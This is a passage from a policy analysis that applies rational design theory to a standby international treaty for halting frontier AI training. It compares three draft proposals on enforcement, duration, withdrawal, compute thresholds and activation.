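Finke assumes that the parties to an AI agreement would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. His evidence is a statement on extinction risk signed by leading AI figures from the United States and China. But scientists and executives don't negotiate treaties, and neither Trump nor Xi has made a comparable statement. The assumption is more reasonable for the active phase, because in the example treaty the halt begins only if both countries vote for it. A government's vote to stop its own companies from training AI is better evidence of fear than a speech, though it wouldn't show how long that government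 meant to continue the halt.

### What a cheater would gain

During a halt, a government that trains in secret might get far ahead of rivals that have stopped. The most important dispute about enforcement is over how far ahead it would get, which depends on whether AI that does AI research would set off an accelerating feedback loop.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says METR's report moved him strongly toward the view that AI will soon automate AI research. It moved him only moderately toward the view that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence, because researchers also need computation to run experiments, and a shortage of it could slow them down.

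If Davidson is right about the shortage, it would be worst for a cheater, who could use only the chips that inspectors had missed. One secret run would then give the cheater a useful but temporary lead. If the feedback loop instead needs little computation, the lead could be permanent.

Suppose that in the textbook game from earlier (3 a year for complying, 5 for cheating, 1 a year after a collapse), a successful cheater keeps its lead and receives 4 a year after the collapse instead of 1. Cheating then yields more than complying this year and in every later year. No weight on the future is high enough to make the state comply, and a patient state is even more tempted to cheat than an impatient one.

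Inspections can restore the incentive to comply if they catch a secret run before it finishes. Leaving aside the first year, suppose a state gets 3 a year if it complies, 4 if its secret run succeeds, and 1 if inspectors catch the run in time. Complying is then the better choice if the chance of being caught in time is above one in three. If success is worth 13 a year, that chance has to be above 83 percent.

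According to Koremenos and colleagues, when a first strike could paralyze an opponent, the enforcement problem in an arms control agreement far outweighs any disagreement about how many weapons each side may have. A halt would resemble that case if the feedback loop is strong. They also warn that uncertainty about behavior makes an enforcement problem substantially worse, because a state can't respond to cheating it doesn't see. An active halt would involve both an enforcement problem and uncertainty about behavior.

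### Who would gain from a halt

The United States leads China in AI, but estimates of the lead vary with the measure. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (2026), puts the current lead at six to nine months.

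Other figures make the two countries look almost equal. Stanford University's AI Index put the performance gap at 2.7 percent in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent in October and called it the lowest on record.

The same gap between two models can be described as a few percent or as several months. If one model scores 97 on a test and another scores 94, their scores differ by about 3 percent, but the second model makes twice as many mistakes. Harder tests separate models more clearly. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers examined the cyberattack abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, against an average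 of 76.2 percent for top American models, as Shen reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

The gap also changes quickly. In early December, a newer Moonshot model matched one proprietary American model within 93 days, though it remained 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on another index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

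It is unclear whether a halt would favor the United States or China. Salib thinks China would refuse to stay permanently second, while Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their own proposal. Both concerns are reasonable. If companies may keep running the models they already have, the United States keeps the better models and China can't train models to match them. But the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China, by Wang's estimate, and a cap on training would prevent American companies from using that advantage to build better models. Chinese developers could meanwhile improve their algorithms below the cap.

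A state that expects to grow stronger gives up the chance to bargain for better terms later when it accepts a treaty that is hard to leave. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, argues that such a state will therefore ask for a larger share of the benefits at the start or for an easier way out.

Suppose two states share benefits of 10 a year for ten years. An equal split gives each 50. One state expects that after five years it will be strong enough to demand 7 a year, which would bring its total to 60. If the treaty locks in the shares, it will want 6 a year from the start. If the treaty ends or allows easy withdrawal after five years, it can accept 5 a year until then. Meyer adds that this may explain why weak agreements often become stricter over time.

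Many people would call China the rising state. Wang used to think it was better placed in the long run, because it has more electricity and more researchers and lacks only chips, but he has changed his mind over the past year. The gap in computing capacity is still widening, and he thinks Chinese chips need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. The two governments can't both be right that their relative position will improve, but if each believes it, both will resist a treaty that is hard to leave.

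This disagreement is milder while the treaty is dormant because nobody has stopped training. It becomes severe when the parties vote on activation, since the date they choose determines who is ahead when the halt begins.

### How many countries matter

The United States and China matter far more to a training halt than any other state. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three frontier developers in the United States with a changing group of dozens in China. Hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek, for example, before early 2025. A treaty binds governments, so these extra developers don't add parties to it, but the Chinese government would have more companies to monitor than the US government.

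More countries would matter as a halt went on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. A country with chips wouldn't need long to prepare. Finke cites a frontier data center built in about four months and a planned gigawatt-scale one that will take twelve.

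Published models help latecomers catch up. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have trailed the best closed models by only four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Theft would help latecomers more, and Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trains an AI that can replace the company's researchers, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the model itself. A halt on training would not stop a thief from using a model it had already copied.

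### Does the theory apply at all?

Rational design theory assumes that states value future gains from cooperation highly, and it excludes crises. A halt that governments activate after a disaster, and under which a cheater could gain a decisive advantage, looks very much like the cases Koremenos and colleagues excluded.

A standby treaty avoids part of this problem because governments would choose its terms before the crisis. They would have time to consider alternatives and would expect to keep dealing with each other for years. The theory should therefore be a reasonable guide to the terms they would write, but it is a much weaker guide to whether they would comply once the treaty is activated.

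The two can't be fully separated, though, because negotiators look ahead. Koremenos and colleagues argue that states will not waste time designing institutions that their own incentives won't enforce. Under their theory, governments that expected the halt to collapse as soon as it began wouldn't seriously negotiate one. They might still sign a treaty that required little of them while it was dormant. Signatures alone would therefore be poor evidence that the parties intended to stop.

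The parties' other dealings could supply the missing incentive to comply. The United States and China trade with each other and have many disputes to manage, so cheating on a halt could damage much more than the halt itself. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason to comply, unless the parties can physically shut down each other's chips. But he notes that reputation matters most if countries with and without advanced AI continue to gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain. Advanced AI is what makes cheating tempting, and it could also make the cheater less dependent on other countries.

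The calm period may also be short. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a treaty might need to be activated before negotiators had finished the text, even if talks began now. They call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or pace frontier development, and would ideally like an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. But governments aren't acting as if they were in a crisis. According to Mills, the US trade representative said after the September summit that there were "no specific new AI developments".

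### Signing before anyone knows whom a halt will favor

States may also accept a halt more readily if they negotiate early, before they can tell whom it will hurt. Similarly, people find it easier to agree on fair rules for a market when they don't know whether they will be buyers or sellers. Koremenos and colleagues write that uncertainty about the state of the world can, under certain conditions, make cooperation easier.

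Suppose a halt will turn out to be worth 12 to one of the two leading countries and −2 to the other. A government that knows it will be the loser refuses to sign, but one that thinks it has an even chance of losing expects a gain of 5 and signs. It should sign as long as it puts its chance of losing below about 86 percent, or somewhat lower if it dislikes risk.

This works only if the governments are unsure, and they may not be. If Washington is convinced that a halt would end its lead and Beijing is convinced that it would make that lead permanent, both may be more than 86 percent sure of losing. Both would then refuse a treaty that would benefit at least one of them.

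How soon the treaty might activate probably matters too. The United States has built every frontier model since 2023, so its officials can be fairly confident about who will lead next year. They should be less confident about 2035, although Wang's estimate for Chinese chips suggests that the American advantage in computation could last that long. This uncertainty should make a treaty that might not activate for ten years easier to sign than one that might activate in six months.

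Koremenos and colleagues also warn that uncertainty about the state of the world can make cooperation harder when combined with a distribution problem. Negotiators who can't tell what a share will be worth may demand a larger one to be safe, or insist on waiting until they know more. No one has tested which effect dominates for a treaty that might never come into use.

Governments find it easier to sign the treaty early, when they don't know who would gain from a halt, but this won't help when they vote on activating it. By then, each government will have a much better idea of whether it is the one that gains 12 or the one that loses 2. In the example treaty, the United States and China can each block the halt alone, so whichever expects to lose will block it unless the danger has become frightening enough to change its calculation.

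## What does the theory predict for each term of a standby halt treaty?

Rational design theory predicts a loose agreement while the treaty is dormant and a much tighter one once the halt begins. In the dormant phase, governments know little about the future and gain little by cheating, so they should want light obligations and easy withdrawal. In the active phase, they could gain a lot by cheating, so they should accept longer notice periods, precise rules and inspections. But they still won't know how long the halt has to last, so they should also want end dates and exit rights.

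### Three drafts compared

Scher and colleagues wrote a full treaty text with commentary. Their ban on large training runs applies as soon as the treaty enters into force. An Executive Council governs the agreement. At first its only members are the United States and China, and each has a veto. Under the council, a technical body tracks chips and monitors training.

Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a similar limit on computation, and concentrates on how the limit should end. Finke recommends terms but does not provide a treaty text.

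Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional treaty" under which developers could train models above a compute threshold if they passed audits of their models, security and management. If the AI safety institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to pause its development. The pause would apply to one model at a time, whereas the other two proposals would stop everyone from training above the limit.

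| Term | Scher and colleagues | Finke | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the restrictions | Entry into force | Start of the agreement | Audits at once, a pause after a finding of unacceptable risk |
| Duration | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Not specified |
| Right to suspend | None, but a central body can approve exceptions | None | None |
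| Notice before leaving | 12 months | 4 months | Not specified |
| Duties on leaving | Give up or disable large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | Not specified | Not specified |
| Changes to the threshold | By the technical body's head for 30 days, then by the council | By the parties, in steps, as conditions are met | By the AI safety institutes |

None of the three has a dormant phase. The closest is an appendix in which Scher and colleagues sketch how governments might build up to the treaty they propose. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration and limited disclosures. They would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most powerful systems and announce large training runs in advance. Those steps could serve as a dormant phase, but under a standby treaty governments would already have ratified the final step.

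### How long should the standby treaty last?

The theory seems at first to predict that the treaty will have an end date, because uncertainty about AI is very high and the link between uncertainty and end dates is the best-supported part of F1.

Koremenos's two models give less reason for an end date in a standby treaty than the general conjecture suggests. In the insurance model, the case for an end date depends on how much a surprise changes the treaty's yearly value to a party. A dormant treaty requires little except reports, so even a dramatic advance in AI would hardly change the burden of membership. In the learning model, the parties use their experience of an agreement to correct its terms. From five years of reporting, they would learn which reports are useful but almost nothing about who gains from a halt.

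An end date could also leave governments without a treaty when they needed one. A five-year treaty that took effect in 2028 would lapse in 2033, and the emergency could come in 2034. Renegotiating the treaty would reopen the disputes that the parties had settled before they knew whom a halt would favor.

Some parties have more reason than others to worry about being locked in. Under the example treaty, four votes can activate the halt, so Japan could be bound by a halt it voted against. An easy right to leave during the dormant phase would protect Japan better than an end date, because Japan could leave without ending the treaty for the other four.

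Scher and colleagues chose unlimited duration with a review conference every three years, and they suggest the interval may have to be shorter. At the pace METR reports, AI time horizons would double ten times between conferences, so yearly reviews would suit a standby treaty better. The case for an indefinite treaty with frequent reviews comes from the logic of the models, but the statistical tests, which covered agreements already in operation, point toward an end date.

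### How long should an active halt last?

Once the halt begins, surprises do more harm, so the case for a limited term is much stronger. A government might accept three years without new models but refuse to give them up indefinitely. F2 also supports a limited term, because a shorter halt gives the parties less to fight over.

Finke compares possible criteria for ending a halt by four standards, including whether they track the level of danger and whether everyone can tell that they have been met. Everyone can easily tell when a fixed date has arrived, but a date tracks danger poorly because it will arrive whether or not AI has become safer. Finke therefore combines a date with a research task. During the five years, a new organization would propose conditions for raising the compute limit, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. Once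 the parties accepted the conditions and developers met them, the limit would rise in steps.

Finke models this on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which governments agreed to study the problem before they agreed on limits. Finke reverses the order, setting the limits first and the conditions for lifting them later, because Finke thinks AI moves too fast for governments to do the research first. Five years under the limits would also show how they affect safety research, which would help the organization write better conditions.

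Scher and colleagues would continue the halt until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Their suggested conditions for ending the halt include a track record, over several years, of solving problems in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Researchers would also have to agree that the methods work. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt it would be enough.

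The two proposals differ most in what happens when governments disagree. Finke's halt ends unless the parties agree on release conditions or an extension, so a government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposal and wait. Under the treaty by Scher and colleagues, lifting the halt requires a consensus of the council, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place on its own. Finke suggests getting around a single holdout by naming a smaller group of parties whose agreement would be enough.

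If governments continue a halt too long, they lose years of benefits from better AI, possibly including medical ones. If they end it too soon, they may not be able to undo the result. That difference favors a halt that continues by default. But governments may refuse to activate a halt that a rival can prolong forever.

A standby treaty, unlike an immediate halt, can leave the length of the halt to be decided at the activation vote. The parties would know by then whether they were responding to a stolen model, which might take months to deal with, or to evidence that developers had lost control of their systems, which might take years. The treaty would still need a fallback in case they couldn't agree. It could, for example, set a first term of two years that would renew automatically unless four of the five parties voted to stop. The halt would then be in force even if talks about the right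 length dragged on.

### Should a party be able to suspend the halt?

Escape clauses address shocks that hit one party much harder than the others, such as a cyberattack on Japan. The theory therefore predicts an escape clause in a standby halt treaty, but this prediction has little support. In the random sample in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016), 19 percent of agreements have an escape clause and 70 percent have a withdrawal clause. Statistical tests have not found that uncertainty makes escape clauses more likely, and arms control treaties rarely have them. None of the three drafts lets a government suspend the limits on its own authority.

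The reasoning behind escape clauses also applies poorly to a training halt. The advantage from an emergency tariff ends when the government removes the tariff and foreign competitors return, but a government that suspends the halt for one training run still has the model after it returns to compliance.

Normally, the model would lose its edge within months because rivals would release better ones. A halt prevents those releases, so whoever trains a model outside it keeps their advantage.

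A higher price doesn't solve this, as the earlier example of the escape clause model shows. In that example, the treaty's future was worth 7 to the government, so it would break the treaty rather than pay more than 7 to suspend it. Suppose a secret advantage is worth only 2 a year but lasts, and the government values each year at 90 percent of the one before. The advantage is then worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 in total. No price makes the government comply, because it suspends the halt and pays at any price up to 7 and breaks the treaty at any higher price.

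If the government had to give up the model after one year, its gain would fall back to 2, and a price of 6 would deter it. Drafters would therefore do better to limit what a party can keep after a suspension than to raise the price. Deletion is hard to verify because software is easy to copy, so the model would have to stay in a monitored facility from the start.

Scher and colleagues take a step in this direction by letting their technical body authorize exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. The exceptions can include training runs above the ban's threshold if the body oversees them. Either the United States or China can veto an exception. A similar clause would let Japan ask for a defensive model, with foreign inspectors present and the finished model under joint control. Japan might not get an answer in time,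 and asking would reveal a weakness in its defenses, but the other parties would know what it had trained.

The proposal by Scholefield and colleagues has less need for exceptions because it allows any model that passes its audits. They explicitly reject the exception that several other proposals make for an international research laboratory.

### How hard should it be to leave?

Governments can make a treaty hard to leave by requiring long notice, demanding a reason, or attaching duties to departure. Koremenos and Nau found longer notice periods in treaties that deal with an enforcement problem. An active halt would have an extreme enforcement problem, so the treaty should require long notice during a halt and short notice while it is dormant.

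This prediction rests on one statistical study, but two other works partly support its reasoning. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes two ways withdrawal clauses may attract members. They insure a state against a bad outcome, and a long notice period protects it from another state's sudden exit. Helfer describes the opposite danger, that states invest less in complying if they expect their partners to leave. Likewise, a company that thought the halt might collapse would keep its training teams together and its data centers ready.

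Past practice is a poor guide to whether the treaty should allow withdrawal. Helfer discusses an earlier random sample of 142 treaties, in which 60 percent had a withdrawal clause but more than half of the security agreements did not. Most of the 142 were bilateral, and Helfer suspects that withdrawal clauses are more common in treaties with many parties.

Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice of withdrawal, which is an ordinary length. It matches the default in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, although Huysmans and Crombez (2016) point out in *Exit Clauses* that more than half of the agreements in Koremenos's sample depart from that default. Finke's four months falls at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analyzed, so most require longer notice.

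Finke chose four months for a scenario in which a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data center. Construction can take as little as four months, so members that could leave within that time could resume training before the outsider caught up.

Construction times justify a short notice period for the state leaving, but a long one for the parties that stay. If the United States gave notice with its data centers intact, it could start training on the day it left. A party without a large site would have to build one, which could take a year. A treaty could require four months' notice if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was catching up, and 12 months' notice for leaving for any other reason.

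The notice period matters less than what a departing state keeps. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023) describes how arms control negotiators try to make progress last, for example by dismantling weapons, but often include a withdrawal clause that lets a party reverse that progress, because a treaty also has to satisfy legislatures and adapt to new threats. Replacing a destroyed missile at least takes time, but a halt on training destroys nothing, so a departing state still has its chips, staff and code when the notice period ends.

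Scher and colleagues deal with this by requiring a departing state, during its 12 months' notice, to move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment out of its territory or make them permanently inoperable. If it tried to build superintelligence after leaving, it could still face "protective actions" ranging from cyberattacks to military strikes. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which produced the draft, reasons that the members would probably include the countries with most of the world's AI hardware, so any of them would be unusually dangerous outside the agreement.

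Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond anything they found in earlier withdrawal clauses. Even the Energy Charter Treaty, with its 20 years of continuing duties, doesn't make a departing state surrender anything. A government might refuse to surrender such a valuable asset. The United States, which has much more computing capacity than China, would have the most to give up. It could also decide that breaking the treaty was no worse than leaving it, and then the other parties would get no notice.

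The draft's commentary lists ways to enforce a departing country's duties without its cooperation. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. New chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep working. Important data centers could be in third countries, which could seize them. Scher and colleagues left these measures out of the treaty text in favor of milder ones. All three would take years to prepare, so governments would have to start during a standby treaty's dormant phase.

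### Who should be able to change the threshold?

Better algorithms affect every party, so the theory predicts a procedure for changing the rule for all of them. C2 (moderate support) predicts that the parties will give some of the work to a central body, and V3 (weak support) predicts that they will keep a veto. A procedure like the Montreal Protocol's, which lets the parties tighten existing limits without ratifying an amendment, would fit both predictions fairly well.

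The pace of the Montreal procedure would not suit a halt treaty, because a change takes about a year from proposal to effect. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so by the time a correction applied, developers could need only a third as much. That may be tolerable if the fall is predictable, because the parties can set next year's threshold in advance.

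Sudden advances are more dangerous than ordinary progress. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, which is close to two years of ordinary progress. In 30 days, ordinary progress cuts it by only about 9 percent. A yearly meeting can therefore keep up with ordinary progress, but governments need an emergency power to respond to sudden advances.

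In the treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change the threshold immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change lasts 30 days and needs the council's approval to continue. It is somewhat unclear how strong this power is, because another clause gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes the emergency change as effective for 30 days "unless the Council objects." The emergency power would be weak if one member could object on the first day.

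Treating increases and decreases in the threshold differently would also help. Some companies lose a few months if officials lower it by mistake, but developers may train models that nobody can recall if officials mistakenly raise it. A standby treaty could let the technical body temporarily lower the threshold on its own, but require the United States, China and at least two other parties to approve any increase.

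The proposals by Finke and by Scholefield and colleagues are less detailed. Finke expects the limit to rise gradually as the parties' conditions are met. Scholefield and colleagues let the AI safety institutes set the threshold, revise it, decide how to calculate it and add other measures if computation proves a poor guide. They don't explain what happens if the American and Chinese institutes disagree.

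A standby treaty also needs a limit on changes to existing models. Developers can improve a finished model with further training, which uses much less computation than the original run. Scher and colleagues therefore set a separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that already exist when their agreement takes effect. The example treaty has no such ceiling, so developers could still make large improvements to their best models after the parties activate the halt, as long as each run stayed just below 10²⁵ FLOP.

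### How law-like should each phase be?

Governments should want hard law if they fear cheating and softer terms if they fear being trapped in the treaty. *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* (2018) describes this conflict as a general problem of cooperation on nuclear security. A standby treaty can ease it by using harder law in one of its two phases than in the other.

Most duties in the dormant phase can be fairly soft, because the parties will probably want to change what they report as they learn. But declarations of chips should be binding and exact, since a government could use an undeclared cluster to cheat later. Scher and colleagues would require each party to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips within 120 days and to update the register every 90 days. A standby treaty could require the same from the day it enters into force, though governments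 might want a higher cutoff while nobody has to stop training.

Scholefield and colleagues discuss a related idea from José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who favor a framework convention on AI. Such a treaty begins with general duties and adds specific ones later through protocols. To reduce the risk of vagueness, Villalobos and Maas would list the expected protocols and a timetable for negotiating them at the start, and settle verification early. A standby treaty would go further by including the specific duties from the start and leaving only their activation open.

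For the active phase, the theory predicts a binding and precise main duty, and an outside body with strong powers to monitor compliance. There is moderate evidence that states delegate more when the temptation to cheat is greater, but it comes from treaties where that temptation was usually much smaller than it would be under a training halt.

The drafts differ more in their delegation than in their obligation.

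| Draft | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | High, with some duties that continue after exit | High for training and chips, lower for banned research | High for monitoring, but low for disputes and rules between the two leading powers |
| Finke | High for five years, with a broad right to leave | Low, since the limit has no figure and the release conditions come later | Low to moderate, since the organization proposes and the parties decide |
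| Scholefield and colleagues | High in intent, but with no terms on duration or exit | Low, since the threshold has no figure and "unacceptable risk" is a broad standard | High on paper, but largely to national bodies |

A single grade for delegation in the first draft would be misleading, because the treaty treats its parties unequally. The Netherlands would have to accept decisions by a council on which it had no seat, including changes to the treaty's main articles, while the United States and China could block any decision they disliked. This is a stronger version of V3 than the theory requires. It also affects inspections, because a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site needs a consensus of the council. China and the United States could therefore each veto inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, it takes a large majority to stop an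 inspection.

Scher and colleagues partly make up for this with other monitoring. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and give written approval before any training run above 10²² FLOP, and each country would keep gathering its own intelligence and receive everything the technical body learned. But those inspectors work at declared sites, and the main danger is an undeclared site. The veto over inspections therefore seems to be the draft's weakest term, given how severe the treaty's enforcement problem is.

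Delegation in the conditional treaty is also weaker than it looks because some tests require a security clearance and deep access to a model, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. American and Chinese officials would then each judge their own country's models. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official AI safety institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organizations that did similar work.

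Drafters also have to decide how precise the trigger should be. A halt could begin after a listed event, such as a model passing a certain test, or after a vote based on a broad standard. Exact tests are hard to write because evaluation is an immature science. The UK institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's warning that passing a test of dangerous knowledge doesn't prove a model is dangerous in practice. Righetti suggests starting with the evidence that would convince a policymaker, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps people without expertise make a biological weapon.

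The same review covers proposals by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, which would require developers to show that their systems are safe. The example treaty instead puts the burden of proof on the governments that want a halt, because four parties must vote for a halt before it can begin.

Scher and colleagues object to waiting for a trigger. Nobody can reliably predict when a training run will produce dangerous capabilities, so the first clear evidence may come from a model that already has them. By then, governments would need to control how people use existing models as well as how developers train new ones. The delay would also give more countries time to acquire chips and build secret facilities. This is a serious argument against relying on a standby treaty instead of halting earlier, but a weaker one against keeping a treaty in reserve, because Scher and colleagues themselves see too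 little political will for a halt now and want an agreement ready for when that changes. The best response within a standby treaty is to allow activation on early warning signs and include a power to restrict existing models.

None of the three ways to start a halt has been tested in practice, so a mix seems safest. Listed events could force a vote within days, and the parties would keep the right to vote at any time for other reasons.

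### The case for an easy exit and the case for barriers

Governments may refuse to activate a halt they can't leave, and a halt that is easy to leave would do more than a strict treaty that is never activated. Finke adds that signatories' views of AI's risks and benefits will probably change faster than their views in other areas of policy. If the agreement leaves them too little freedom, they become more likely to violate it. A government that feels trapped may start a secret training run, while an open exit would give the others time to respond. End dates may also make the treaty quicker to negotiate.

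The argument for barriers to withdrawal is that leaving can't be fully undone. A party that leaves can rejoin, but the others can't make it forget what it learned or be sure that it has deleted its models. The first exit could also end the halt. Scher and colleagues worry that if one country left to race for superintelligence, others would follow, which would give each country a reason to leave first.

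End dates create the same problem at a time known in advance. Finke, who recommends an end date, accepts that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could prepare for a larger effort. Governments might then have to extend the limits to cover those preparations, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. Companies could also concentrate their lobbying around the end date.

This effect could be very large. Suppose the number of available chips doubled every year (an invented rate) during a halt that limited only training runs, and algorithms improved threefold a year. After five years, developers could train with 32 times as many chips and algorithms 243 times as efficient, a combined increase of nearly 8,000-fold. After Finke's two-year extension, the increase would be about 280,000-fold. A longer halt would therefore lead to a bigger jump unless the treaty also limited chips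 and research, as Scher and colleagues propose. Finke's plan to raise the limit in steps would soften the jump if the parties agreed on release conditions, but not if they failed to agree and the limit lapsed.

An unlimited halt could also end in a jump, but investors would have less reason to pay for idle data centers if they didn't know when, or whether, training would resume.

A rough calculation shows how the two arguments compare. Suppose a successful halt is worth 10 to a government, and an outsider has a 20 percent chance of catching up. If the outsider does catch up, the government loses 20 if it is stuck in the halt but only 5 if it can leave. On average, the strict halt is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and the halt with an exit is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7.

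However, the government's main rival can also use the exit. If the rival leaves and gains a lasting lead, the government loses 40 instead of gaining 10, a difference of 50. Each percentage point of that risk therefore lowers the value of the halt by 0.5, so the easy exit is worth having only if it raises the risk by less than 6 percentage points.

These numbers are invented, but they show why reasonable drafters could disagree. The benefit of an exit depends on how likely outsiders are to catch up and how badly that would hurt. The harm depends on how much a rival would gain by leaving. In a trade agreement, a rival gains little by leaving because other countries can respond with tariffs of their own, so an easy exit usually makes sense. In a halt, that gain could be much larger than any of the other numbers.

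Finke and Scher and colleagues disagree less about withdrawal than their notice periods suggest. Finke recommends a withdrawal clause mainly because a country outside the agreement might develop frontier AI, and would omit the clause if there were no such country. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that the members could prevent there being one. Nvidia and other American companies design most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the special memory they use. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could stop outsiders from getting new chips, and the chips outsiders already had would wear out or become obsolete.

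If that is right, controls on chip exports can largely replace the right to leave. The team concedes that research outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in computation, but expects this to take many years. It might happen sooner if smugglers had already moved large numbers of chips or if someone stole an advanced model. A clause that let parties leave only when inspectors confirmed that an outsider was close to the frontier would cover that possibility without letting them leave at will.

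The two arguments conflict much less in the dormant phase. Nobody has stopped training, so a government that leaves gains little over the others, and an easy exit makes governments more willing to join. The activation vote already protects the United States and China from being trapped in a halt they oppose, but it doesn't protect Japan, the United Kingdom or the Netherlands individually. The treaty could give these three some protection by letting an outvoted party leave within a short period after the vote, on condition that it didn't train above the threshold for the first year.

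### What to settle now and what to leave open

Governments should settle a term early if it will be harder to agree on once they know who gains from a halt. They should leave a term until activation if the right answer depends on what caused the emergency. Each remaining term needs a starting value and a procedure for changing it. "Moderate" evidence again means that at least two kinds of evidence agree.

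| When to settle it | Term | Reason | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | The vote that activates the halt | Governments can't yet be sure whom a halt will favor | Weak: two case studies of vetoes, and an untested argument about signing early |
| Now | Chip declarations and inspections | A government that plans to cheat will hide chips before activation | Moderate: case studies and a random sample link delegation to the temptation to cheat |
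| Now | No suspension on a party's own authority | A party could keep the advantage it gained | Weak: arms control practice and a formal argument |
| Now | Easy exit while dormant, long notice once active | A party that is about to leave won't accept new barriers | Weak: one statistical study of notice periods |
| Now | What a departing party must do with its chips | Preparing to enforce this duty would take years | None: no close precedent |
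| Now | What happens if the parties can't agree on renewal | One party could otherwise end the halt by doing nothing | Weak: a few treaties |
| Now, with a revision procedure | The compute threshold | Algorithms improve steadily and sometimes suddenly | Moderate: case studies, a random sample and the Montreal Protocol |
| Now, with a revision procedure | The ceiling on further training of existing models | Developers will find new ways to improve them | Weak: comparison with the lists in the Chemical Weapons Convention |
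| Now, with a revision procedure | Dormant-phase reports, in a treaty without an end date | The parties will learn which reports are useful, and a lapse could leave them unprepared | Weak: models favor this, but tests link uncertainty to end dates |
| At activation | The length of the first halt, with a fallback term | The right length depends on the emergency | Moderate for a limited term, none for leaving its length open |
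| At activation or later | The conditions for lifting the halt | Nobody can yet define how safe is safe enough | Weak: comparison with the ozone treaties |
| At activation or later | Exceptions for particular training runs | The need depends on the threat, and the parties can require joint control of the model | Weak: tests haven't linked escape clauses to uncertainty |
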